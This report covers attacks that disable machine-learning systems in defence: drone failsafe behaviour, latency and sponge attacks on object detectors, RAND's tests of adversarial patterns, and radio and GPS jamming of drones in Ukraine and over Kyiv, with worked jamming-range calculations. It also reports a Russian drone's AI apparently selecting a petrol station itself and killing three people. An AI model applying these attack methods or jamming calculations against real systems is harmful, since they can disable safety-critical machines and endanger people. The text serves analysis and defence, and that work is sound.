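# Jamming and shutdown attacks on machine learning systems used in defence and critical operations

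## Disabling a machine-learning system without deceiving it

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from training on examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Armed forces use such models to find vehicles in aerial video and to steer drones; companies use them to drive taxis and to move goods around warehouses. In all of these jobs, the model depends on sensors, radio links, a computer with spare processing time, backup software and, usually, a person who watches and can step in. Together with the model, these make up an ML-enabled system, and an adversary who wants to defeat the system can attack any part of it.

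Researchers have concentrated on attacks on the model itself, mostly inputs that make it give a wrong answer. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks that slow models down, calls availability "an increasingly consequential complement" to that work. Availability means that the system answers, and does so in time. An adversary who attacks it may not need to know anything about the model. For example, a radio jammer works equally well against a remotely piloted drone whether or not the drone has a model, and however good that model is.

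### One drone, part by part

In one example system, a small drone carries a camera, a model picks out vehicles in the picture, and an operator on the ground decides what to do about them. The drone's software comes in layers, which *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes for small drones in general.

A flight controller forms the lowest layer of a drone's control system. It reads the motion sensors, drives the motors and keeps the aircraft level. Mission software in the layer above sends it commands, such as flying to a waypoint. The machine-learning model belongs to the upper layers, so the drone can stay in the air without it.

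The rest of the chain has good public documentation because PX4, a flight-control program for drones, is open source. PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes what the aircraft does when each part is lost.

If glare or a laser blinds a drone's camera, the model receives no usable images, and the drone keeps flying but can't do its task. Some drones also use a camera to measure their own movement, so blinding it disables part of their navigation too.

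Satellite navigation (GPS and its European, Russian and Chinese counterparts) gives the drone its position. If the drone loses it and has no other sensor that can measure speed or position, the PX4 autopilot estimates position for a limited time by dead reckoning (adding up the drone's movements), then treats the position as invalid. A multi-rotor drone under a pilot's direct control switches to a mode that holds altitude but not horizontal position. A multi-rotor flying itself tries to return home, which requires a valid global position. If it can't, it lands, which requires at least a local position estimate, and if it lacks that too, it descends. A fixed-wing drone cannot hover, so it circles at a constant bank angle for a set time before it comes down.

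When a drone loses its pilot's radio link, it keeps following the last stick position it received until a short timer runs out. By default, it then holds its position for some seconds in case the link comes back. After that, it does what its owner configured it to do, which may be to return, land, cut its motors, or do nothing. Returning is the attractive option, but it depends on navigation, so an adversary who jams both the radio and the satellite signal can cut the link and also stop the drone from returning.

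The model often runs on a second computer that sends commands to the flight controller. If the commands stop, the PX4 autopilot waits for a set delay and then switches to another flight mode. A slow model is harder to detect than one that has stopped, because its commands can still arrive on schedule when they are based on an image that is a second old. A timer that checks only for missing commands will not trigger. The operator can also fall behind while every link is working, and may miss a real alarm among hundreds of false ones.

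A drone has no substitute for its motors. The PX4 autopilot can detect a failed motor from the current it draws and, on some aircraft, rebalance the others. Its kill switch stops all the motors, and if this happens in flight, "the vehicle will start to fall", according to the manual. The owner of a PX4 drone can change or switch off many of these responses, and a military drone may well behave differently.

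### Availability and integrity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a common vocabulary for attacks on machine learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, define an availability breakdown as deliberate interference that disrupts the ability of others to get "timely and reliable access" to a model's services. The word "timely" matters, because a correct answer that arrives after its deadline, the latest moment at which it is still of use, counts as a failure. An integrity violation is interference that makes the model work against its purpose and produce the predictions that the adversary wants. (NIST has a separate class for attacks that extract private information, which disable nothing.)

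In ordinary security usage, an availability attack is any attack that stops a system from working, or from working in time, so cutting a radio link is one. For models that predict or classify, Vassilev and colleagues list three ways to break availability: corrupting the training data, tampering with the model's parameters, and sending inputs that make the model use unusual amounts of energy or time. They do not list jamming, and they leave attacks on the platform that hosts a model to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. That is reasonable for a document on machine learning, but anyone who used it as a checklist for a drone would miss the most obvious attack.

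Availability and integrity attacks also leave different traces. An integrity attack produces a wrong answer, which someone can in principle check. An attack on speed, as Gu and colleagues point out, is often designed to leave the answer unchanged, so a monitor that tracks only accuracy can miss it.

In radio, jamming drowns a wanted signal in unwanted energy, while spoofing deceives the receiver with a false signal. The US Federal Aviation Administration defines jamming of satellite navigation as emissions that "do not mimic" the satellites' signals but interfere with a receiver's ability to acquire and track them. Its guide for pilots, excerpted in the RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), defines spoofing as transmitting signals like the real ones, which the receiver may track instead. Jamming can make a receiver lose its position and time reference, while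 spoofing can make it report a false position. The effects of spoofing may be delayed and may persist after the transmission ends.

In the FAA's *GPS Interference* briefing, Christina Clausnitzer explained why jamming and spoofing work. GPS signals are very weak, so other transmitters easily overpower them, and they carry no authentication or encryption, so most devices accept whatever signals they receive. Jamming is thus an attack on availability. Spoofing begins as an attack on integrity but can also become one on availability, since the FAA guide lists outright loss of satellite navigation among its effects.

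### Three routes to a standstill

An adversary who wants to disable the system can deny it its inputs or links, exhaust its computation, or trigger its own stop.

Denial covers jamming, as with attack drones in the war in Ukraine, blinding a sensor, and cutting the connection to a distant data centre. Latency attacks work by exhaustion, making a model take longer or use more energy. Gu and colleagues contrast them with a denial-of-service attack on a website, which typically floods it with requests. A latency attack can use a single input of ordinary size that sets off a disproportionate amount of internal computation, so a filter that counts requests may let it through. Triggering a stop requires no extra computation. In one experiment described in Gu and colleagues' survey, researchers fed a robot's audio channel short phrases that sounded like safety warnings, and the robot halted because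 its makers had trained it to be careful.

Some attacks are hard to classify because they cause false outputs in order to slow the system down. An object detector proposes many overlapping boxes around the things in a picture, then runs a clean-up step to discard the duplicates. The more boxes there are, the longer this step takes. Phantom Sponges, an attack that Gu and colleagues describe, alters the image so that the detector proposes many extra boxes around nothing while still finding the real objects. Each extra box is a false detection, which looks like an integrity violation, but the adversary uses the false detections only to cause delay. Gu and colleagues count this as a latency attack, which seems right because a work cap, a fixed limit on how many boxes the clean-up step accepts, bounds the delay whether or not anyone recognises the boxes as false. In a crowded street, however,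 the cap may also discard real objects.

The routes also overlap. A jammer that cuts a drone's control link ends the mission indirectly, by triggering the autopilot to land or return home.

### When stopping is safe

Engineers use the term "fallback" for what a system does when a part it relies on is lost or late. A fail-safe system falls back to a low-danger state. *Fail-safe Systems*, an explainer from the engineers' professional association IEEE, traces the idea to railway signalling in the late nineteenth century, where a broken wire or a failed relay made the signal show "stop". A spare part gives less assurance, because the system can still fail dangerously if the spare is lost too. A fail-operational system, by contrast, keeps doing its essential task after a fault, perhaps more slowly or less well.

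*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a fail-safe policy mathematically. Each kind of fault has a set of safe states, S, and a smaller set within it, M, contains the minimal-risk conditions in which the vehicle can end its task. A valid policy must bring the vehicle into M within a finite time and keep it inside S until then. Both sets depend on the fault. For example, a drone that has lost its camera has more safe options than one that has lost a motor.

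A warehouse robot can usually reach a minimal-risk condition almost at once by braking to a standstill on a flat floor. An aircraft has to land first, which takes some control and somewhere to do it. In the air, a multi-rotor drone that stops moving drains its battery by hovering, and a fixed-wing aircraft that stops moving forward falls.

A car can stop, but not always safely. *Contingency Planning* warns that the stopping manoeuvre might itself cause a collision when other road users do not behave as the planner assumed, and *Key Safety Design Overview in AI-driven Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) adds that robotaxis which halt after a major failure can disrupt the traffic around them. Even a safe stop can harm the system's owner. If all the robots in a warehouse stop, nobody is in danger, but the warehouse cannot ship goods, which may be all the adversary wanted.

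Aircraft designers therefore tend to favour fail-operational fallbacks, including runtime assurance, in which a monitor hands control to a simple trusted backup before the aircraft crosses a safety limit. In *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026), a degraded drone slows down and flies back to base. The paper assumes that a flight computer fails about once in 10,000 hours and sets a target of less than one in ten million for hazardous failures. If both figures are per hour of flight, the monitor can miss no more than about one in a thousand faults if the drone is to meet the target. This calculation applies to accidental faults. An attacker chooses the moment and can hit every drone within range at once, so an hourly failure rate is a poor guide to what happens under attack.

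### How feasible is deception?

One reason to expect disruption is that deceiving a machine-learning system is hard in the field. The best-known test of this for military uses is *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2022 by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects from a model posed less risk to the US Department of Defense than academic work implied, and that cheaper and more effective methods often existed.

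In one imagined scenario, one side searches for a valuable vehicle with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications, while the other side tries to hide it. The hiding side has to work through the physical world. If it could alter pixels inside the searcher's network, it could do worse things there than fool a classifier.

For the camera test, the team fixed printed patterns to a Jeep, drove it through high desert and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. When added digitally to test images, the patterns had cut detection to nearly zero on three models. On the real Jeep they confused the models only up to about 100 feet, because the camera could not resolve them from higher up. Zhang and colleagues estimated that at realistic distances the pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field. They also calculated that a pattern which worked 99 per cent of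 the time would still expose the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds in video at 30 frames a second. This probably overstates how often the vehicle would be detected, because it assumes that errors in successive frames are independent. A pattern that fools a model in one frame will probably fool it in the next, which is taken from almost the same angle.

Not knowing the model hindered attackers less than the report's headline findings imply. On a standard set of small images, an attacker with full knowledge cut a classifier's accuracy from 73 per cent to 8, and one who knew neither the design nor the training data still cut it to 18. The images were simple and similar to one another, so the result may not apply to military models, but it suggests that delivering an attack physically is harder than working without knowledge of the model.

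In the audio test, two crude methods reduced accuracy more than a sophisticated adversarial attack did. A program that identified speakers from their voices was right 82 per cent of the time on clean recordings. Its accuracy fell to 70 per cent under the adversarial attack, 56 per cent with added static and 32 per cent at a reduced sampling rate. Turning the volume down had little effect, leaving accuracy at 75 per cent. The comparison is not quite fair, because the adversarial attack was built to fool transcription software. It could do that every time when fed in digitally, but it failed when sent over the air.

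Attackers will prefer cruder disruption for some purposes. Zhang and colleagues observe that a transmitter which puts false information or noise into a radar image can fool people as well as software, so it would make no sense to settle for noise that fools only the software. But crude methods have weaknesses too. Simulated metal reflectors on vehicles cut a radar model's detection score from 57 to 32, but retraining the model brought it back to 56. In a real radar image, the bright spots would also have invited a second look. Drawing attention is a serious drawback for someone who is hiding, but it hardly matters to someone who wants to bring down a drone. The RAND study is about hiding, so its results give little evidence of which attack someone targeting a drone would choose.

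Zhang and colleagues also noted a newer audio attack that needed no inside knowledge and worked over the air in 70 to 100 per cent of laboratory tests, and they warned that the risk could grow. They left out decoys because they lacked time and resources and because the sponsor preferred it. But decoys matter in their scenario because people had to confirm every detection, and enough false ones would keep those people busy until the searching side gave up on the system.

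## Radio jamming of attack drones in Ukraine and the shift to onboard guidance

The war in Ukraine gives better evidence of how armies try to stop drones. Drones carry out 95 per cent of battlefield strikes there, according to the former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026). Many of them are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which both armies jam constantly. A pilot steers these small aircraft by live video, often straight into the target.

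### How a jammer breaks the control link

An FPV drone normally has two radio links, one carrying the pilot's commands to the drone and one carrying video back. To cut the command link, a jammer has to overpower the pilot's signal at the drone's receiver. A hand-flown attack drone that loses this link usually crashes somewhere in the countryside, according to Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones*.

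The outcome depends on the ratio of jamming power to signal power at the drone, written J/S. In free space, with nothing in the way, radio power falls with the square of distance, so:

J/S = (Q / (P × G)) × (D / R)²

Here P is the power of the pilot's transmitter and D is its distance from the drone. Q and R are the jammer's power and its distance from the drone. G is the advantage the pilot gets from antennas that concentrate the signal and from processing that separates it from noise. The formula assumes that the jammer has no such advantage.

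Suppose the pilot has a 1 W transmitter 10 km from the drone, with 20 dB (a factor of 100) of antenna and processing gain, and the jammer transmits at 10 W. When the drone is R km from the jammer, the jamming-to-signal ratio (J/S) is 10/R². If the link fails once the jamming is as strong as the signal, it fails within √10 km, or about 3.2 km, of the jammer.

Real radios fail at somewhat different signal-to-noise ratios, but equal strength is a reasonable threshold. It roughly fits the display of VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system described in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study by Kateryna Bondar for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Under heavy jamming, the signal-to-noise reading on the pilot's screen drops to around zero or below, and zero means equal strength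 if the reading is in decibels.

Geometry favours the defender because an attacking drone flies away from the pilot's transmitter and towards the jammer. If the jammer in the example stands beside a target 10 km from the pilot, the link fails 2.4 km short of the target. The pilot can reduce the jammer's reach by transmitting with more power, but halving it takes four times as much.

The video link is vulnerable for a different reason. Its receiver is beside the pilot, so when the drone nears its target, the drone and a jammer at the target are about equally far from the receiver. Neither signal then has an advantage from distance, and the jammer needs only to be stronger than the drone's small video transmitter. In *Inside Ukraine’s Fiber-Optic Drone War* (Altman, 2025), the commander of the drone battalion in the Ukrainian National Guard's Azov brigade, call sign Yas, said that Russian forces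 had learned to jam the standard video frequencies as well as the control channel.

### What terrain and frequency hopping change

Terrain can help either side. A hill between the jammer and the drone may protect the drone completely. A ridge can also block the pilot's signal as the drone dives towards a target behind it, even with no jammer present, while a jammer near the target may still have a clear path to the drone. Low antennas favour the jammer because, over long distances close to the ground, radio power falls roughly with the fourth power of distance, which weakens the signal from the distant transmitter more than the signal from the nearby jammer. If that applied to both signals in the example, the jammer's reach would grow from 3.2 km to 5.6 km.

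Drone crews therefore use relays. Yas described landing a repeater on the roof of a building before sending an attack drone inside. A relay shortens D in the formula. With the same power and gain, a relay 1 km from the drone would cut the jammer's reach to about 320 metres.

Frequency hopping makes the jammer cover more spectrum. The transmitter and receiver change channels together, in a sequence that the jammer's operator does not know. The jammer has to follow each hop very quickly or spread its power over all the channels. If the pilot's radio hops over 100 channels and the jammer covers them evenly, each channel gets 0.1 W, and the jammer's reach falls to about 320 metres. (This assumes that the 20 dB in the example did not already include the benefit of hopping.)

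That is close to what CSIS reports for portable Russian jammers, which protect valuable equipment within a radius of about 200 to 300 metres. The match may be a coincidence, because the power and bandwidth of those jammers will vary. Russian forces also use larger, generator-powered jammers that cover much wider areas.

Radios that stay on fixed frequencies perform badly against either kind of jamming. The US company Skydio learned this with its X2 drone, which was designed to American requirements from the early 2010s, when little jamming was expected on the battlefield. In Ukraine the X2 lost communications and range, which hurt Skydio's reputation.

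Changing frequencies protects drones from jamming only until the other side reacts. Yas told Altman that Russian forces find a way to jam a channel, distribute it quickly, and do the same again when the Ukrainians switch channels. Some interference is accidental. So many drones fly that they crowd one another's frequencies, and the commander of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told CSIS that Ukrainian jammers often disrupt Ukrainian drones.

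### From lock-on to impact

With terminal guidance, a drone no longer needs its radio link in the last stretch of its flight. The pilot still flies it to the target area by hand. If the drone meets jamming on the way, a pilot using VGI-9 can switch on a cruise control that holds altitude, speed and direction, and the drone may regain its link after passing through the jammed area.

The pilot then searches the video for a target and selects it. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of this step in a field outside Kyiv with the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The target was an old car an employee was driving along a dirt road. When a red flash on the monitor showed that the drone had locked on, the pilot let go of the control stick, and the drone flew itself to the car.

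In a demonstration for CSIS of the same company's guidance module, after lock-on, one algorithm followed the target from frame to frame, another flew the drone, and a neural network updated the target's outline as it moved. All of this runs on a small computer behind the camera, so the drone keeps steering if a jammer cuts the radio link. If the link still works, a pilot using VGI-9 can adjust the drone's course towards a weaker part of the target.

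The method depends on the drone locking onto its target before jamming cuts the pilot's link. CSIS reports that recognition ranges grew from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in the best conditions. The Lupynis steers itself for the last 500 metres, which takes about 18 seconds at 100 km/h. A lock at 500 metres or 1 km happens outside a 300-metre jamming bubble. If the jammer reaches 3.2 km, a 1 km lock comes too late, because the pilot loses the link before the drone can recognise a target to select. Cruise control can carry the drone across a jammed area, but it does not help if the target is inside it.

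### How good are the hit rates?

The best-known estimate, from CSIS, is that terminal guidance raises the success rate of drone strikes from around 10 to 20 per cent to around 70 to 80 per cent. The numbers come from interviews in which several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies told CSIS's Bondar that they were correct. Some of those companies sell the guidance. Nobody seems to have compared the hit rates of guided and unguided drones against similar targets under similar jamming.

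The estimated gain from onboard guidance depends heavily on the baseline. Front-line operators told Bondar that cheap FPV drones usually succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. Compared with a skilled pilot, a guided drone at 70 to 80 per cent is only 1.4 to 2.7 times as successful. The study's headline figure of "three to four times" fits only the upper end of its own baseline, since a rise from 10 to 80 per cent would be an eightfold gain.

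It is also unclear which flights the hit rate includes. A drone that loses its link several kilometres from the target never gets a lock, and leaving such drones out would make the hit rate look higher. If 40 per cent of drones were lost on the way and 75 per cent of the rest hit, the rate per launch would be 45 per cent. A hit also does not always destroy the target. Operators expect the guidance to bring the drone within a "reasonable radius", so it will probably strike the tank but perhaps not where the armour is thin.

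CSIS adds that drones with guidance often need only one or two attempts per target, compared with eight or nine without it. Success rates of 75 per cent and 12 per cent would produce almost exactly those numbers, so this is probably the same estimate restated rather than separate confirmation.

Still, a large improvement is believable, and a sizeable part of it might appear even without jamming. Bondar's interviewees described signal delays of two to three seconds. In that time, a vehicle at 64 km/h, the top speed one Ukrainian guidance kit can handle, moves between 36 and 53 metres. Onboard steering removes this delay, along with the effects of the pilot's shaking hands and of losing signal behind the last row of trees.

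### How many drones have it?

In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI guidance, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million ordered that year. Bondar told Breaking Defense that the figure included only drones certain to have AI guidance and that the real total might be much higher. She estimated that the armed forces wanted it on at least half of the drones they bought in 2025, although they had published no target.

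Reports from 2026 suggest that the use of onboard guidance grew, but they don't give a total. A drone developer for the National Guard said that both sides had the technology but did not yet use it widely, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which appears to date from early in the year. In August, an analyst with the 413th unmanned systems regiment said that a significant share of modern Ukrainian drones could lock on to a target and finish the attack without a link, according to 24 Канал's Ukrainian news report *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026). In October, NPR reported that dozens of units used the Lupynis.

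No comparable hit rate for 2026 appears to be public. In Ukrinform's *Три хвилини на ціль* (2026), the National Guard's commander, Oleksandr Pivnenko, wrote that the frequency of drone hits had doubled during the year and that of destroyed targets had more than quadrupled. These are counts, which also rise when units fly more drones, and they do not separate guided drones from the rest. The 70 to 80 per cent figure still comes from interviews from before March 2025, and both the jamming and the guidance have changed since.

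### Fibre-optic control

Replacing the radio with a cable is simpler to engineer. A fibre-optic drone carries a spool of thin glass fibre that unwinds behind it, and the commands and video travel through the fibre as light. Radio jammers cannot disrupt this link, although microwave weapons aimed at the drone's electronics might still work. The crew also sends no radio signals that the enemy could use to find it.

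Russian forces were the first to use fibre-optic drones, starting in spring 2024, according to the Kyiv Independent. Ukraine followed quickly but had trouble with supply. In May 2025 Yas told Altman that less than 5 per cent of his battalion's drones used fibre, because good manufacturers had waiting lists of two to three months. In NV's *Ukraine’s drone mastery overwhelms Russia’s numerical superiority*, a member of another brigade estimated that fibre-optic drones flew about half of the missions that ordinary FPV drones would otherwise have flown. Vivdych reported in *20% to 70%* (2026) that by September 2026 fibre-optic drones made up 70 per cent of the drones the National Guard used, up from about a fifth.

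The Russian share may be higher still. In Gwara Media's *Russians expand area for using fiber optic drones in Kharkiv Oblast* (2026), a Ukrainian drone operator put it at 90 per cent of the drones used for attacks in the combat area there. This figure is weaker than the National Guard's because it is one soldier's estimate of the enemy's equipment on one part of the front.

Yas estimated that a working fibre-optic drone had about a 50 per cent chance of hitting its target, while a radio drone's chance could fall to 30 per cent in bad conditions. He was speaking loosely, and sometimes used the 50 per cent figure for merely reaching the target. Both estimates come from one commander on one front, so they are easier to compare with each other than with CSIS's figures. His 30 per cent is well above CSIS's baseline of 10 to 20 per cent, so units or definitions evidently differ a great deal.

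Fibre-optic drones have drawbacks. Yas said that careless handling can tear the fibre and that a drone with a range of up to 10 km cost about $1,200. In CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia’s Battlefields*, the analyst Samuel Bendett said that the spool makes the drone larger, heavier and slower, and so easier to shoot down. Soldiers in the same article complained of limited range and long preparation.

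Range has improved since then. Yas's battalion had used drones that reached 15 km and knew of Russian ones that reached 30 km. A year later, the operator near Kharkiv reported 50 km cables. *Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km Long* (Safronov, 2026) reports that a Chinese company was selling 100 km reels on the Russian market in November 2026, though a small drone may not be able to carry one into combat with a useful warhead. The methods of cutting the link described in the U.S. Army's *Fiber Optic Drones* require physical access to the cable and have had little success.

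If the CSIS figures are right, the National Guard's choice is a little puzzling. The Fourth Law's guidance module costs only $50 to $100, and guided drones supposedly hit 70 to 80 per cent of the time, against about 50 per cent for fibre. One likely explanation is that the higher rate does not hold for whole missions, because terminal guidance protects only the last kilometre or so of the flight, while a cable protects all of it. Fibre also gives the pilot a clear picture and control until impact, which may matter more to a crew than a higher hit rate.

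### The limits of onboard guidance

Onboard guidance protects a drone from radio jamming, but the drone then depends entirely on its camera and software. Fog, rain, snow and darkness degrade the images from ordinary and infrared cameras. Even in clear air, snow on the ground can cause errors in a model trained on summer images of the same terrain. The Fourth Law's module includes a camera, but good thermal cameras are expensive to fit to drones that crews expect to lose.

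Distant targets are hard to detect because they fill so little of the picture. At 1 km, a camera 640 pixels wide with a 90-degree field of view covers a strip 2 km across, so a six-metre vehicle is about two pixels long. At 300 metres, the vehicle is about six pixels long. A programmer with the National Guard told Euromaidan Press that detection becomes unreliable when the target is only a few pixels across. The same limit applied to RAND's printed patterns. A zoom lens or a higher-resolution sensor helps, but zooming narrows the view and higher resolution means more data to process.

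More processing requires a heavier computer that draws more power, which reduces the drone's range and the explosives it can carry. Many developers settle for a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, and compress the model to fit. The model must also run fast, because a small software delay can make an interceptor miss another aircraft when closing at high speed. Computing power therefore limits accuracy as well as recognition.

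If the target passes behind a building or through smoke, the drone's tracker might lock onto something next to it. With a working radio link, the pilot could take over again, but the jamming that forces the drone to rely on onboard guidance also prevents the pilot from correcting the error.

The evidence on decoys is mixed, even within the CSIS study. It reports that AI can spot decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but it also lists inflatable tanks and false artillery among the things that confuse both recognition software and operators. Developers respond by retraining their models on new footage, which works until the enemy changes the decoys. Fibre also helps against decoys because its clearer video makes it easier for a person to recognise an inflatable vehicle, as the U.S. Army article notes.

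Defenders can also change how the real target looks. In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb attacked Russian airbases with drones hidden in trucks. 24 Канал reported that some drones lost their signal, continued along a programmed route and struck the aircraft automatically. The analyst Kateryna Stepanenko told Euromaidan Press that Russian crews afterwards repainted aircraft and laid tyres on them to make them match a drone's stored images less well.

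Automatic target recognition was still weak in early 2026. An officer of the Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly missed targets that good pilots could spot, even Russian tanks in open fields, although developers had plenty of footage of them. The founder of Lancelot Systems, a German company, said that its model identified Russian vehicles with more than 80 per cent certainty. That figure appears to be the model's own confidence score for vehicles in selected pictures, not its accuracy in combat. Missed detections are less of a problem for terminal guidance than for drones that search alone, because in terminal guidance the pilot has already found the target and the software only has to follow it.

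### Does jamming push armies towards autonomy?

There is much truth in the argument that jamming forces armies to let drones act without a pilot, since drones that are cut off from their pilots can't otherwise keep working. Norwegian journalist Marius Valle made this argument in the headline of *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026), roughly "Jamming is forcing AI drones into being in Ukraine". The step-by-step account above also shows why an army would move steering on board. However, the same article reports that people still fly the drones by hand until the last stretch, and it expresses doubt that full autonomy is militarily desirable.

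Most of the other evidence indicates that operators choose the targets. CSIS found this in early 2025. NPR found the same for the Lupynis in 2026, as did 24 Канал for Ukrainian strike drones that year. Stepanenko likewise described Russian drones as able to pursue a target once an operator has set it. Even the Lyutyi, a long-range Ukrainian drone that reportedly carried out up to 80 per cent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flew parts of its route on its own but relied mainly on an operator for the final approach. A drone that pursues a target its pilot chose is not an autonomous weapon under US Directive 3000.09, whose definition requires that the weapon itself can select targets.

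Operators seem to choose most targets, but not all of them. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. Analysis of the debris showed that the drone had chosen the target itself using an AI system, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026). Wreckage can show that a drone carried software able to choose a target, but it is harder to tell from wreckage whether the software did so on a particular flight. The article also mentions the Bumblebee, a drone from the American businessman Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. Ukrainian soldiers say it can pick a target from a stored set and attack it with or without a pilot.

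Ukraine would want onboard guidance even without jamming, because it is short of soldiers. Livingstone (2026) reported in *‘We don’t have infantry’* that front-line units often had 50 to 60 per cent of their authorised strength and that some had 30. Software that takes over the steering lets one operator handle more drones, as a representative of the Ukrainian company Frontline Robotics told the press in August. It also shortens training to between half an hour and a day, according to CSIS.

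Jamming pushes armies either to protect the link between operator and drone or to do without it, and for short-range attacks they have often found it easier to protect it. Ukraine's National Guard faced some of the heaviest jamming in the world, and by September 2026 its main response was to fly drones on fibre-optic cable, which keeps a person in control all the way to the target. The success of fibre is the strongest evidence against the simple argument that jamming drives armies to onboard guidance.

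How much further armies go in handing control to software probably depends on how far the jamming reaches and the range at which a drone can lock on. If the jamming reaches 300 metres and the lock works at 1 km, the pilot can choose a target and leave only the steering to the software. If the jamming covers many kilometres, the pilot may lose contact with the drone before there is a target to choose. A fibre-optic cable keeps the pilot connected, but only within its length. Beyond that range, or against a target that has moved since launch, an army without a working link has a much stronger reason to let the software choose the target.

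## Satellite-navigation jamming over Kyiv

A drone that flies hundreds of kilometres to a city cannot trail a cable, and it may have no radio link to its operator for most of the flight. Satellite navigation is the cheapest way for such a drone to find its target, so Ukraine jams the signals around Kyiv. On 2 December 2026, Russian drones hit the city despite the jamming and killed at least nine people.

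### Why a small jammer is enough

GPS satellites orbit about 20,200 km above the Earth, and each one spreads its signal over more than a third of the planet. The signal that arrives at a receiver has a power of about −130 dBm. (The unit dBm gives power in decibels relative to one milliwatt, so one watt is 30 dBm, and every 10 dB down means a tenth of the power.)

A jammer's signal also weakens with distance, but it has much less far to go. In free space the loss in decibels is:

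loss = 32.4 + 20 log₁₀ f + 20 log₁₀ d

Here f is the frequency in megahertz and d the distance in kilometres. At the main civilian GPS frequency, 1,575 MHz, the loss over 10 km is about 116 dB. A 1 W jammer 10 km away therefore delivers 30 − 116 = −86 dBm. That is 44 dB more than the satellite delivers, or roughly 23,000 times the power.

A GPS receiver can tolerate a good deal of interference because each satellite's code is known in advance, which lets the receiver detect a signal weaker than the background noise. An ordinary civilian receiver works until the jamming is about 3,000 times as strong as the signal, so the 1 W jammer would defeat it out to about 28 km if nothing stood in the way. Buildings and hills shield many receivers on the ground, but a drone in flight usually has a clear line to the jammer.

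A drone pilot can counter jamming of the control link with a relay or a stronger transmitter, but these remedies don't work for satellite navigation because the user can't move the satellite closer or increase its power.

### Kyiv's two jamming zones

Serhii Beskrestnov, better known as Flash, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, described the city's defences on the day of the attack. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* quotes him as saying that one electronic-warfare "dome" stops Shahed drones from using GPS to attack and another works against those that operators control by radio. The Shahed is an Iranian design, and Russia builds its own versions under the name Geran. His description does not specify whether the GPS dome jams satellite signals or spoofs them.

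Beskrestnov had announced the radio-control zone a month earlier. It targets mesh radio, in which a chain of modems relays signals so that an operator in Russia can steer a drone far inside Ukraine. Militarnyi's *KI Insights* (2026), which covers a report by a Kyiv research centre of that name, puts the reach of a chain at 150 to 175 km from the farthest ground station, about twice the 2025 figure. Russian forces have used towers along the Belarusian border for strikes on Kyiv, which is about 90 km from that border. The relays delay the video, but this matters little when the target is a fuel depot.

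24 Канал reported that setting up the zone took several weeks and required hundreds of sites in the city for antennas and other equipment. Beskrestnov said the zone had forced Russia to pause, modify its drones and look for other solutions.

### The attack of 2 December

Russia launched 35 jet-powered attack drones that day, nearly all of them at Kyiv, and 29 flew towards the city between 13:00 and 18:00, according to h.ua's *Атака дронами на Київ 2 грудня* (2026), a digest of other outlets' reports. Ukrainian forces intercepted many of the drones on the approaches to the city. One drone hit an infrastructure site in the Dniprovskyi district, killing three people, and debris from another set fire to balconies on a nine-storey block of flats. A drone also came down just outside the German embassy in the city centre at about 16:00, according to Meduza's *Russian drones hit central Kyiv, killing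 at least 6* (2026). The toll in the capital later rose to at least nine dead and 49 injured.

Beskrestnov thought the jamming had worked. He wrote that, with GPS and radio control both blocked, autonomously guided Shaheds were striking the city "practically 'at random'". In the fuller version reported by 24 Канал, he said that a Shahed on its standard program keeps searching for a target it cannot find until its fuel runs out, while one running a different algorithm may attack almost anything.

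He advises the government that built the zones, so he has an interest in saying that they work. The damage is consistent with his account but does not prove it. Some of it came from drones that air defences had shot down, and nobody can tell what a drone was aimed at from where its debris fell. The infrastructure site may well have been deliberately targeted. Germany's ambassador said there was no proof so far that the strike on the embassy was intentional, according to h.ua.

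Better evidence about the guidance comes from an examination of an actual drone, although the examiner, Ukraine's military intelligence service, is also part of the Ukrainian state. In November it published its findings on a Geran-5 K5-K, a jet-powered drone with a 90 kg payload and a range of 1,000 km. Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Geran-5 K5-K and Russia’s Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation* that the drone carried an anti-jam antenna, an inertial navigation unit, a mesh modem and a camera system called Susanin, which compares the ground below with stored images.

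Beskrestnov had said in October that both the Geran-4 and the Geran-5 had optical navigation, according to NV's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation* (2026). The day after the attack, the analyst Oleh Katkov described the Geran-5 family in similar terms in 24 Канал's *Ориентируются без GPS и атакуют гражданские объекты* (2026). This evidence makes autonomous guidance on 2 December likely, but doesn't establish which drones used it or how well it worked.

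### Antennas that cancel the jammer

Navigation satellites are high in the sky, while most jammers are on the ground. A controlled reception pattern antenna, or CRPA, uses this difference by combining several small antennas, called elements, so that signals from the jammer's direction cancel out.

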